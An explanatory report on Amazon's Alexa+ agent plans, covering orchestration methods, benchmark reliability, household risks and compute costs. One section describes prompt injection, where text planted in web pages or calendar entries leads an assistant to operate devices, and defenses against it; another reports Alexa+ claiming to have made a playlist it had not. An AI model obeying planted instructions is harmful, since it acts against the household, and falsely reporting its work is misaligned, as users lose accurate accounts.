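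### A fixed routine, a plan or a loop

An assistant's steps can be chosen at different times. With a fixed routine, the customer or a programmer chooses them beforehand. With a plan, the model writes out all the steps before the first one runs, leaving blanks such as "arrival time" for software to fill in. With a full agent loop, the model chooses the next step after each result.

The table shows each method applied to Maya's request, assuming that every model call takes one second, every tool call takes half a second, and a driver accepts immediately. These are round numbers for comparison, not measurements of Alexa+.

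| Method | Flexibility | Model calls | Silence after Maya says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | Same destination and same friend every time | None, if simple rules can recognize the command and the "yes" | 1.5 seconds |
| Plan made in advance | New destinations and friends, but only the problems that the plan foresaw | 3 | 2.5 seconds |
| Loop | Can respond to any result | 7 | 5.5 seconds |

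The loop calls the model seven times: to read the request, Maya's first answer, the two search results together, her second answer, the booking, the driver's details and the delivery notice. Four of those calls and three tool calls come after she says "yes". The planner needs the model only to read the request and her two answers. Ordinary software can then run the remaining tools in order, copy 6:22 into the blank and read out a prepared reply.

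A plan is therefore much faster when everything goes as expected, but it does badly when something happens that the plan doesn't cover. A plan might include a branch for "no car available" but no step for a reply from the ride company saying that the library's street is closed and offering a drop-off two blocks away. With a loop, the assistant would read that reply and ask Maya whether she minds walking. This flexibility requires extra model calls, which add to both the delay and the running cost.

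The time difference between a loop and a plan grows with the number of steps. In a loop, each additional step that depends on the previous one adds a model call and a tool call, which together take a second and a half under the table's assumptions. Ten such steps would take fifteen seconds, which is tolerable on a screen that shows progress but very long on a speaker that stays silent. With a plan, the same ten tool calls would take five seconds, plus the time to write the plan.

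The two methods can be combined. The model writes a plan, software carries it out, and the model is called again only if a result doesn't fit. Maya's request would then take three model calls if everything works and perhaps five if no car is available. This looks like the best compromise for a voice assistant, provided that the software can tell when a result doesn't fit. It can easily detect a missing car, but an "eta" that means something else is harder to catch because the value looks normal.

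Amazon has not disclosed which method Alexa+ uses. Its claim that Alexa+ can string API calls together fits either a plan or a loop. Its advice on error messages implies that the model reads at least some results before deciding what to do next, which rules out a purely fixed sequence. Even less is known about Moonraker. Engineers reportedly tested it with Sonnet for "advanced reasoning", but this doesn't show which method it uses, because a stronger model could write a better plan, make better decisions after each step, or both.

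## What can go wrong when Alexa acts on its own?

Maya's ride and text message took five tool calls. If one of them had gone wrong, Sam could have received the wrong arrival time, a message about a ride that didn't exist, or nothing at all. An assistant that gets almost every step right can still fail at a sizable share of requests, and some of its mistakes will cost the customer money.

### How small errors add up

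If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a five-step task succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to work about 99% of the time. Shortly before Alexa+ launched, an Amazon employee quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon must solve hallucination problem before launching AI-enabled Alexa* said the difficulty was "getting it to be working close to 100 percent of the time".

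An agent that checks its results can do much better. Suppose Alexa notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. The probability that a step succeeds is then

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988

and a five-step task succeeds about 94% of the time.

| Steps | No recovery | 80% of failures noticed and retried once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98.8% |
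| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% |

In this example, 1.2% of steps still fail. Alexa doesn't detect the failure in 1.0% of steps, and both attempts fail in the other 0.2%. A third or fourth attempt would therefore help very little. But if Alexa detected every failure, a single retry would raise the success rate of the five-step task to almost 99%. Better checking would also use less computing time than more retries, provided that the checks themselves use little.

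A retry can also do harm. If the ride company books a car but its reply never arrives, the call looks like a failure, and repeating it would send Maya two cars. Alexa can safely repeat a search, but before repeating a booking it should ask the company whether an order already exists. Alexa could also attach the same code to both attempts, so the company's software can recognize the second as a duplicate.

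The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true. Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench tests of customer-service agents, reports that once a voice agent mishears a name or email address, "everything downstream fails". The 77% can still be right in that case, because the task was already lost at the first error. But a shared cause of errors changes the result. If a noisy kitchen caused all of Alexa's errors, they would all fall in the noisy 5% of requests, and the other 95% would succeed. Retrying would hardly help, because the kitchen would still be noisy. So the 77% may be too low, and the estimated gain from retrying is probably too high.

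Research on how smart home agents recover when something goes wrong is at an early stage. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) introduced a small set of tests for this because earlier work had focused on common household commands.

### How reliable are voice agents now?

The 95% in the formula is an assumption. The closest measurements come from tests in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to solve their problem. In Sierra's τ-bench (tau-bench) family of tests, the customer might want to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent has to follow the company's rules, and it passes if the company's records are correct at the end.

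The current spoken version is τ-Voice 2.0. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 50 tasks each for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and runs each task three times. Phonic 1.1 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, with 82.8%, followed by Phonic 1 with 79.9%, Google's Gemini 4 Live with 75.0% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with 74.5%.

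Those are large improvements over GPT-Realtime-2.1, an OpenAI system that was still among the leaders in August and scores 45.7% on the same test. For an earlier version of the test, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) reported that a text agent completed 85% of 278 tasks, while voice agents completed 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but the ranking within the new version leaves little doubt that voice agents have become much better at using tools.

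Artificial Analysis publishes the average of the three runs, but a household also needs to know whether a request that worked once will work again. An average of 82.8% could mean that Phonic 1.1 passed 83% of the tasks in all three runs and failed the rest every time, or that it passed only 48% in all three runs and the other 52% in two of them.

A direct measurement comes from Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexWorld*, who ran five voice systems through 144 scenarios, most of them phone calls to institutions such as banks and insurers. The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded in 49% of its attempts. GPT-Realtime-2.1's results show the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time:

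| | Measured | If every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 43% | 43% |
| At least one success in three | 66% | 82% |
| Three successes out of three | 21% | 8% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the 43%. The measured figures are closer together because the system handled some scenarios nearly every time and others almost never. This consistency helps customers who stick to requests that have worked before, but it makes retries less useful to an assistant that relies on them, since requests that fail once are the most likely to fail again.

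These scores are probably lower than a new assistant would get in a quiet living room. The callers had difficult problems that self-service had failed to solve, the audio sounded like a noisy phone line, and better voice systems have come out since. But the gap also appears in another test. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 213 workplace and airline scenarios and found a median gap of 44 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

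DuplexWorld tested five voice systems, including Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, which completed about 1% of its tasks. Nova 2 Sonic was good at taking turns in conversation and the best of the five at ignoring distractions, but in most of its calls to institutions it used fewer tools than the job required. This is weak evidence about Alexa+, which combines many models, but it shows that a voice system can be pleasant to talk to while completing almost none of its tasks. Amazon's figures for how much people talk to Alexa+ are therefore a poor measure of how reliably it acts.

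Choosing the right tool is usually easier than using it correctly. *TabAgent* (2026), which used records of agents working through the text-based τ²-bench, found that failures came mostly from wrong arguments and missed policy steps. For Maya, a wrong argument would be Sam Lee's number instead of Sam Ortiz's, and a missed policy step would be booking the car before she had agreed to the fare. Sierra also reports that voice agents complete one part of a request and forget the rest, a fault Moonraker would have to fix.

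Assistants are more likely to fail when a request is vague, such as "Text my friend." On CAR-bench, a test of assistants for drivers, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the ordinary tasks in all three attempts, but only 46% of those in which it had to work out what the driver meant. Average scores can also mislead a buyer. GPT-5.2 averaged 68% on single attempts, slightly better than Claude's 67%, but it solved only 53% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with Claude's 58%.

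Some failures in the older tests were caused by errors in the tests themselves. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because the others had problems such as ambiguous task descriptions or answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Sierra has since corrected many of its tasks.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 85.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.1%. Sonnet got 93% of simple commands right, but only 81% of those that combined several devices or conditions and 69% of those that set up an automatic action for later. An agent also failed a task if it changed a device that it should have left alone.

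### The fish tank and other accounts

In October 2025 a software engineer at Amazon asked a test version of Alexa+ to turn off a light. According to Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'*, the engineer wrote on an internal channel that Alexa had switched off the whole power strip, including the aquarium filter, "and killed my fish". The Next Web repeated the story in its article on Moonraker, but the incident involved other unreleased features, and both outlets rely on this one engineer's message.

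The mistake is still instructive because it involved only one step and would have been hard for Alexa to detect. The light did go off, so checking the light would not have revealed the error. To catch it, Alexa would have had to check what else had changed and treat an aquarium filter as more important than, say, a phone charger.

Other employees complained about music starting at 3 a.m., an assistant that wouldn't stop talking, and waits of up to five minutes for a response. More than 6,400 employees belonged to the channel, and dozens reported that routine tasks began failing after they linked the new features. People write in such a channel mainly when something goes wrong, so the messages don't show how often failures occurred. Business Insider saw no messages from after October. Amazon replied that the testers had used a different version from the public one, that such testing was standard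 in development, and that the "overwhelming majority" of customer feedback was positive.

The released product has also had harsh reviews. In the summer of 2026 the technology reviewer David Pogue, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, gave it 135 tasks on an Echo Show lent by Amazon, and it got about half of them right. Pogue's test is more systematic than the messages from Amazon's employees, since he prepared the questions beforehand and filmed the session. But he took many of the tasks from Amazon's list of things to try, so they favor features Amazon wanted to show off, and he doesn't weight them by how often people use them. A household that mostly sets timers would see far fewer failures. Faults in one account also affected several tasks. The assistant had mistaken his Spotify subscription for the free version, and for hours it couldn't play the songs he named.

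Alexa+ moved calendar appointments flawlessly, and it ordered an Uber after Pogue had chosen a car and confirmed the trip. But a dinner order went badly. Alexa+ asked whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats, and kept returning to the question even though Pogue chose Grubhub several times. If it can't use that answer in the next step, it is some way from being able to pass an arrival time from one company to another.

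Alexa+ also said it had done things it hadn't. When Pogue asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, it told him it had created "a fresh playlist" and then played the finale of *Company*. He later learned that the feature didn't work with Spotify. The customer soon hears a mistake like this in a single-step task, but in a chain the assistant would build the next step on the false report, which is one of the unnoticed failures in the formula.

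Pogue's most important finding for Moonraker is that Alexa+ "can't actually send texts", though he understood that the feature was coming soon. If he was right, "book me a ride and text my friend" would have failed in the summer of 2026 because Alexa+ had no tool for the second half of the request. His finding also casts doubt on Amazon's launch example of February 2025, in which Alexa+ booked a table and texted a friend about it.

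Amazon told Pogue that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having" and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. Neither Pogue nor Amazon has published data showing how typical his experience was.

### One speaker, many people

An Echo in the kitchen answers anyone who says its wake word, which can include children, guests and people on television, while a phone usually has one owner and a lock screen. This matters little when the worst outcome is the wrong song, but more once the speaker can spend money, send messages in somebody's name and open doors.

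Alexa could place orders by accident. In TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’*, Reddit users described Alexa+ responding to commands they had never given. These reports are anecdotes, but laboratory tests show a similar weakness. In DuplexWorld, GPT-Realtime-2.1 ignored only 41% of the sounds and remarks it should have ignored. Ray and colleagues describe an agent that stopped mid-sentence to answer a customer who had said "Give me a moment" to someone else in the room. That mistake was harmless, but if Alexa took a stray "yes" as approval just after reading out a price, it could buy something the customer didn't want.

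A child can also give an order on purpose. Amazon's rule about an explicit "yes" is little help here, because a child can say "yes" too. Alexa has to recognize the voice to establish who agreed.

Voice recognition can accept the wrong person, such as a sister who sounds similar, or refuse the right one, such as an owner with a cold. A stricter setting reduces the first error but increases the second. Amazon could sensibly be lenient about lights and strict about payments, but a chained request may include both, and the whole job would then be completed only if the speaker passed the strictest check. If a guest says "turn off the lights and get me a taxi", Alexa might turn off the lights but not order the taxi.

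Some actions can't be undone. Alexa can turn a lamp back on, but it can't take back a text that someone has read, and a restaurant that has started cooking may not refund the meal. A multi-step task can also fail partway through. For example, Alexa might buy two nonrefundable concert tickets and then find that no babysitter is free. It would be safer to look for the babysitter first, then make the bookings that the customer can cancel, and buy the tickets last, though the concert may sell out in the meantime.

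To act for people, Alexa also needs access to their accounts. Booking a ride requires a home address and a payment card, and sending a text requires the contact list. When Maya asks Alexa to tell Sam her arrival time, she agrees to share where she will be and when. On a shared speaker, the same ability could let a guest ask where she has gone.

After Pogue complained, Amazon's engineers read through his entire history with Alexa+, with his permission, to find the faults. They could do this only because Amazon keeps the history in a form that its staff can read, though the company maintains that it keeps customers' data strictly private. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's recordings for years and undermined parents' requests to delete them.

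A family may have to choose between the privacy of leaving fewer recordings with Amazon and a speaker that can recognize who is ordering. To tell Maya from her children, Alexa needs to store what her voice sounds like. When Amazon changed its recording settings in 2025, it warned customers that Voice ID, its name for voice recognition, might not work for people who chose not to save their recordings.

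### Instructions from strangers

In a prompt injection attack, someone outside the household plants a sentence in a web page, message or calendar entry that a language model can mistake for an order from the customer. This can work because the model receives both instructions and information as text and can't always tell them apart. In 2025 researchers showed that planted text could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home, and Google strengthened its defenses in response.

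The danger grows with the number of things an assistant can do after reading a text. A speaker that can only read a calendar aloud would read out the planted sentence, which would be mostly harmless, but an assistant that can also make payments, send messages or operate door locks might act on it. Moonraker's reported purpose is to link actions across services, so it would combine tools that read text from outsiders with tools that can take actions an outsider might want.

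One defense is to limit the assistant to actions the customer's request calls for. Maya asked for a ride and a text, so nothing in the ride company's reply should be able to make Alexa unlock her front door. This works well against crude attacks, but it makes the agent loop less flexible. If the ride company replies that the library's street is closed, Maya wants Alexa to act on that message, but a message planted by an attacker would arrive the same way. A sensible compromise is to let outside text change the details of a job, such as the drop-off point, but have Alexa ask the customer before adding a new kind of action or a new recipient.

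### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard takes back some of the convenience that a single request was supposed to provide.

| Risk | Safeguard | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| A misheard or accidental purchase | Read back the item and price, then wait for "yes" | Another exchange for every purchase |
| An order from a child or guest | Voice recognition, or a spoken code | Setting up a profile for each person, and refusing some genuine requests |
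| Many small purchases that add up | A spending limit | Blocking a large order that the owner wants |
| An action with no undo | Do it last, or wait a few seconds before sending | Slower results, and sometimes a missed ticket or car |
| Too much access to accounts | A separate, narrow permission for each task | More setup, and chains that stop when one permission is missing |
| Planted instructions | Ask before any action outside the original request | More questions when plans change |

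Amazon's most fully documented safeguard is confirmation, which requires Alexa to state the full price and wait for a "yes". Each member of a household can also link a separate ride account. Amazon has let owners turn off voice purchasing from its own store, or protect it with a four-digit code, since long before Alexa+. A code is simple and doesn't rely on recognizing anyone's voice, but people have to say it aloud, possibly in front of their children. None of these measures caps total spending, so someone could confirm ten rides at $12.50 each and spend $125.

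Confirmation works only if Alexa reads out the right details. Alexa+ told Pogue that a MacBook Neo started at $639 while its screen showed $696. He noticed because he had a screen, but an Echo Dot owner would have heard only the lower price. EVA-Bench fails an agent for this kind of mistake even if all its tool calls are correct, because the customer has agreed to something other than what the agent is about to do.

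People also stop listening when an assistant asks for confirmation too often. If Alexa books a table, a ride and a babysitter, it could ask the customer to approve three separate prices, and by the third the customer may say yes out of habit. Alexa could combine everything into one question, as it did with Maya's fare and Sam's surname, but it can only include details it already has. If the ride price rises while Alexa is booking the table, it has to ask again. A limit set beforehand, such as "any car under $20", would avoid the second question, but Alexa might then book a $19 ride that Maya would have refused.

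Asking for confirmation wouldn't have saved the fish, because the engineer would have said "yes" anyway. Most people also don't want a speaker that asks "Are you sure?" before turning off a light. A narrow permission might have worked. The owner could mark the filter's outlet as one that Alexa must never switch off without asking. That takes perhaps a minute in an app, if the app offers the option and the owner thinks of the fish beforehand.

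## Why might Moonraker cost more than $100 million in a year?

An assistant that carries out several actions has to call its language model several times, and each call repeats most of what the model has already read. Amazon also needs enough GPUs to serve the busiest hour of the day without keeping customers waiting. Together, these can push the yearly cost of a feature that costs a few cents per use to $100 million or more. But the reported forecast is hard to reconcile with Amazon reportedly lining up only hundreds of GPUs for Moonraker.

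### How the tokens add up

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time, the orchestration software has to send it the instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far, along with whatever has happened since the last call. Suppose the first call contains *B* tokens and every step adds *a* more. The second call then has *B* + *a* tokens of input, the third has *B* + 2*a*, and so on. Over *n* calls, the total input is

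*nB* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Maya's ride and text message took seven model calls in a full agent loop. If she names the library and Sam at the start, Alexa can skip one exchange and needs six. If the context starts at 6,000 tokens and grows by 500 with each step, those six calls use 36,000 + 7,500 = 43,500 input tokens. A question that takes a single call, such as "What's the capital of Peru?", uses 6,000.

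In short chains, nearly all the input is the starting context, which is sent again with each call. The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of calls, so its share grows as chains get longer. Twelve calls use 105,000 tokens, 2.4 times as many as six calls. At 25 calls, the two parts are equal.

The 6,000 and the 500 are assumptions, since Amazon hasn't published figures for Alexa+. They could be far too low for jobs that involve a website. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, and the company's standard browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request. If Alexa booked the ride through an ordinary website, it might need ten calls, with 12,600 tokens at the start and 3,000 more per step. That comes to 261,000 input tokens, six times as many as booking the ride through an API. The website tasks that companies define for Alexa+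 in advance may need fewer tokens.

### What would one request cost?

Engineers reportedly tested Moonraker with a Sonnet model. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the current version, Sonnet 5.5. If the model writes 150 tokens per call, Maya's request costs about 9.6 cents, of which 8.7 cents is for input. The question about Peru costs about 1.4 cents.

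Most of the input is repeated, so the model's computers can store their work on it and reuse it, which is called prompt caching. Storing costs $2.50 per million tokens, a little more than ordinary input, but each reuse costs only $0.20 per million. In Maya's request, the computers process and store 8,500 tokens once and reuse stored work for the other 35,000.

| | Question about Peru | Maya's request |
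|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 6 |
| Input tokens | 6,000 | 43,500 |
| Output tokens | 150 | 900 |
| Cost without caching | 1.4 cents | 9.6 cents |
| Cost with caching | 1.4 cents (nothing to reuse) | 3.7 cents |

Caching therefore cuts the cost of the chained request by about 60%, from seven times the cost of a simple question to less than three times. It works only if the steps follow one another quickly, because at the $2.50 price the stored text expires after five minutes. If a driver took six minutes to accept the ride, Amazon would have to pay to store it again.

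Planners forecasting early in 2026 would have seen higher prices. ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model* lists prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens for the Sonnet model available then. At those prices, Maya's request would cost 14.4 cents without caching. The price fell by a third with the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

Nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic knows what Amazon pays for Claude. Anthropic negotiates discounts with large customers, and Amazon is one of its biggest investors. In 2026 Amazon may not have been paying by the token. The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs* and The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) both cite a report from the technology news site The Information that Amazon will switch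 to paying by the token in 2027. According to The Decoder, Amazon pays for hours of computing until then. If so, that might explain why Moonraker, which was tested with Claude, had a budget for GPUs instead of tokens. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the new terms would raise its costs.

The published price still gives a sense of scale. At 3.7 cents each, $100 million would pay for about 2.7 billion chained requests a year, or 7.4 million a day, which is more than Amazon's own staff would plausibly make. But 30 million customers would reach that number if each made one every four days, which is plausible for a feature that people like. If the forecast mostly covered the cost of answering requests, the planners probably expected a wide release. But it may instead have mostly covered GPUs that Amazon would have to hold whether or not anyone used them.

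### Longer reasoning and pictures

The reported tests used Sonnet for "advanced reasoning" and "visual responses", both of which require more computing. A reasoning model can generate hundreds or thousands of tokens to work through a hard request before it answers. The customer never hears them, but they take as much computing as any other output. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, from eesel, a company that sells customer-service AI, lists these tokens as output for another Claude model, charged at the full output price.

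If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each of Maya's six calls, the cached cost of her request would rise by 6 cents, from 3.7 cents to 9.7 cents. Long reasoning could therefore cost more than the rest of the request. Alexa also can't speak until the model finishes reasoning, so long reasoning suits a background job better than a conversation.

Pictures can add input or output. Anthropic counts the screenshots that a model receives from its tools as input, and each one stays in the context for the rest of the job. If a screenshot of 1,500 tokens arrived with the second call, it would add about half a cent to Maya's request with caching. That is small compared with the cost of the reasoning, but taking a screenshot of every page would add it many times. Displays for Alexa's screens add output instead. If the model wrote each layout itself, one of 1,000 tokens would cost a cent,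 compared with about a thirtieth of a cent for a spoken sentence of 30 tokens.

### How many GPUs does $100 million pay for?

Another way to test the forecast is to divide it by the hourly price of a GPU. A year has 8,760 hours, so $100 million a year is about $11,400 an hour. The number of GPUs that could be rented around the clock for that amount depends heavily on the chip and on who is renting it.

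Nvidia's H100 and H200 are older chips, and the B200 and B300 are newer and faster. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates market rents for all four on November 28. AWS, which presumably supplies Alexa's chips, rents them to outside customers at several prices. It sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* gives the rates for these from early in the year, and Spheron's *AWS Capacity Blocks Pricing 2026* gives the rates from July 1. Spheron competes with AWS and wants AWS to look expensive, but it cites AWS's own price list. Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* shows what AWS charged for a B200 server in April, depending on how long the customer commits. Where a source prices a whole server, the table divides that price by the server's eight GPUs.

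| Chip and terms | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs that $100 million runs all year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, market rent, November | $2.95 | 3,870 | EconoTimes |
| H200, AWS reservation, early 2026 | $4.98 | 2,290 | ITPro |
| B200, AWS, three-year commitment, April | $6.15 | 1,860 | Holori |
| H200, market rent, November | $6.88 | 1,660 | EconoTimes |
| B200, market rent, November | $9.52 | 1,200 | EconoTimes |
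| B200, AWS, one-year commitment, April | $11.22 | 1,020 | Holori |
| B200, AWS reservation, from July | $12.36 | 920 | Spheron |
| B300, AWS reservation, from July | $14.04 | 810 | Spheron |

At most of these prices, $100 million pays for well over a thousand GPUs. It pays for only "hundreds" if they are the newest chips at AWS's highest prices. The planners wrote their forecast before the July price increase, but $100 million could still have bought only hundreds then. The discounts that Holori lists for April imply a price of about $14 an hour for a B200 without any commitment, which is enough for about 800 GPUs.

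The two reported figures can both be right only if "hundreds" means 800 or 900 GPUs running day and night all year, and the Alexa team pays roughly what an outside customer would. With 500 GPUs, $100 million a year would be almost $23 per GPU-hour, well above any price in the table. Buying the chips outright doesn't explain the total either. Each of the 500 GPUs would have to cost $200,000, more than the roughly $162,000 AWS would charge a customer to rent a B200 for three years at the April price.

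Another possible explanation is that the hundreds of GPUs may have been for testing, while the $100 million may have included a release later in the year. The dates fit, since the chip documents are apparently some months older than the budget document. If Amazon used 500 GPUs for the first half of 2026, at $10 an hour each, they would cost about $22 million. The remaining $78 million would pay for almost 1,800 GPUs in the second half. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have misread a document, but no published account mentions a planned increase in chips.

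Somebody may also have confused GPUs with the servers that hold them. The AWS servers described in *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025) and *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024) each hold eight GPUs, B200s in the first and H200s in the second. For a year, $100 million would run about 230 B200 servers at the three-year price or about 290 H200 servers at ITPro's price, and both numbers are in the hundreds. But The Next Web and Android Authority both wrote "hundreds of Nvidia GPUs", so the mistake would have to come from Business Insider or from Amazon's own document. The explanation also fails for the largest servers, because AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a server with 72 GPUs at about $762 an hour, and $100 million would run only 15 of those for a year.

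Amazon could also charge its own teams a price that differs from all the published ones. Holori lists the same B200 server at $49 an hour with a three-year commitment and $90 with a one-year commitment, so the choice of accounting price alone can nearly double a forecast. AWS might charge Alexa only for hardware, electricity and staff, in which case the same sum would cover more chips and the gap would widen. Or "GPU costs" might loosely include fees for Claude, networking or storage, which would narrow the gap. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one could be true.

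### Paying for the busiest hour

The GPUs in the table run all year, but customers use Alexa unevenly. They ask for things in the morning and around dinner, and hardly at all at 4 a.m. A company that summarizes documents can let work pile up at busy times and finish it overnight. Alexa has to answer within seconds, so Amazon needs enough GPUs for the busiest hour, even if many are idle for the rest of the day.

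Suppose customers make 2.4 million chained requests a day, an average of 100,000 an hour, and one GPU can handle 1,000 an hour. If the requests came evenly, 100 GPUs would be enough. If the busiest hour brings 300,000 requests, Amazon would need 300 GPUs, and each request would cost three times as much. Amazon would probably also want spare capacity for events such as a big storm, when many people might look for a ride at once while drivers are scarce, and Alexa would need extra model calls to deal with the failures.

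Renting more GPUs for a few hours each evening is difficult. According to ITPro, AWS customers book Capacity Blocks for periods of one day to several weeks and pay in advance, so a customer who needs the GPUs only from five to eight in the evening still pays for the whole day. AWS also sells spare capacity by the hour, and Holori puts the price of a B200 server bought this way at about $27 an hour. But AWS can take that capacity back at short notice, which makes it poorly suited to tasks Alexa has to finish, such as booking a taxi.

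GPUs were also scarce when the planners were writing. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that helps AI companies find computing power, wrote in *The Great GPU Shortage* that renting a cluster of GPUs was "like trying to buy drugs". AWS raised its reservation prices by about 15% in January 2026 and had raised them again by July, by roughly 20% for the older chips. A team that expected to launch a demanding feature late in the year therefore had good reason to claim its GPUs early, even if that meant paying for them while they sat idle.

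The Alexa team is part of Amazon, so it doesn't rent chips like an outside customer, but its GPUs still cost Amazon money. One takeaway in Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* is that AWS can earn money from new capacity as soon as it comes online. If a GPU is kept free for Alexa's evening rush, AWS can't rent it to someone else. When chips are scarce, their market price is therefore a fair measure of what Moonraker costs Amazon, even if the company's internal accounts show a different figure.

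Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents had risen over the year while token prices had plunged. He attributed the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that bought its AI by the token would have paid less for a chained request as 2026 went on, but a project that reserved GPUs at market prices would not.

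The shortage may be ending. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. But in EconoTimes' figures from two days earlier, only the B300 had become cheaper over a week, by 5.7%, while the other three chips had become more expensive. The H200's price rose by 14.7%, so these estimates are a rough guide at best. Any relief came too late to change costs for most of 2026.

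### A small sum for Amazon, a larger one for Alexa

For Amazon, $100 million is a small sum. The company expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). That is about $25 million an hour, so Amazon spends the equivalent of Moonraker's projected GPU budget every four hours. Earlier in the year it had forecast about $200 billion, and the increase would pay for Moonraker about 200 times. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because capital spending buys buildings and equipment that last for years, much of it for AWS to rent out, while Moonraker's forecast covers a single year and may be mostly running costs.

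Amazon still has a reason to watch costs. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, mainly because of investment in AI (Amazon, 2026). At $100 million a year, Moonraker would take up almost 1% of the 2025 figure.

The Alexa team has a much smaller budget, and it was apparently already far over it. In July 2026 Business Insider published a second article based on internal documents, about Amazon's efforts to cut the cost of Alexa+. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), a Taiwanese report on that article, dates the documents from late 2025 to early 2026. A machine-written summary puts Alexa's projected AWS bill for 2026 at about $1.7 billion, nearly three times the previous year's, and the cost per user at 60% above target. Such summaries can get numbers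 wrong, so these figures are less reliable than the $100 million.

If the figures are right, Alexa's bill for 2025 was around $600 million. The bill rose partly because Alexa+ reached many more people in 2026, but that doesn't explain the 60%, which is a per-user figure. With the same number of users at the target cost, the bill would have been about $1.06 billion, so the overrun was roughly $640 million.

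AWS is also part of Amazon, so paying this bill moves money from one division to another, and the cost to the company depends on how AWS sets its prices. An AWS bill normally includes storage and ordinary computing as well as AI. Alexa's projected bill equals about 1.3% of AWS's total 2025 sales of $128.7 billion.

Moonraker's $100 million would be about 6% of Alexa's $1.7 billion bill, though it isn't clear whether that bill already includes it. If it does, cancelling Moonraker for all of 2026 would have removed less than a sixth of the overrun, and delaying it partway through the year would have removed even less. Most of the excess would have come from the version of Alexa+ that customers were already using. But postponing an unreleased feature takes nothing away from customers, which may be why the planners suggested it.

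## How could Amazon make Alexa cheaper to run?

While some Amazon engineers were testing Moonraker with a Claude model, the wider Alexa team was trying to use Claude less. Business Insider reported this in its second article, about two weeks after its Moonraker article. Most of the methods it describes work best on simple requests, and only some would help with chained requests like Maya's.

### The second leak

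Eastmoney's one-sentence news flash *报道：亚马逊已对Alexa进行重新设计* (2026) dates the report to July 23. According to TechNews, Amazon had begun handling more Alexa+ requests with its own models and was also using caching and more "deterministic" responses, in which a given command always produces the same result.

The amounts come from a weaker source, the same machine-written summary that put Alexa's 2026 cloud bill at about $1.7 billion. It gives savings of nearly $450 million, and targets of about 50% more capacity and 40% faster responses. It dates the documents to early 2025, whereas TechNews dates them to late 2025 and early 2026. TechNews is almost certainly right, because Alexa+ had barely begun its trial in early 2025, and Amazon could hardly have known by then that the cost per user was too high. If the summary has the year wrong, its amounts may be wrong too.

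If the $450 million is a saving on the 2026 bill, it would cut the bill by about a quarter, to $1.25 billion. Alexa would still be almost $190 million over its target.

### Requests that don't need a large model

Amazon saves the most when Alexa doesn't call a large language model at all. In a December 2025 talk by members of the Alexa+ team, the engineer Luu Tran said, "You don't need an LLM to handle the Alexa stop use case" (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Ordinary code can recognize "stop", set a timer or turn off a lamp, at almost no cost and with less delay.

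Fixed code could bring back the old Alexa's trouble with unforeseen phrasings. Amazon can reduce this problem by passing everything the code doesn't recognize to a model. Commands that the code recognizes but misinterprets are harder to handle. If Maya says "stop" while Alexa is booking her car, she may want it to stop talking or to cancel the ride. Fixed code can still do the predictable steps in a chained request, such as copying 6:22 into a message, but something else has to work out the plan first.

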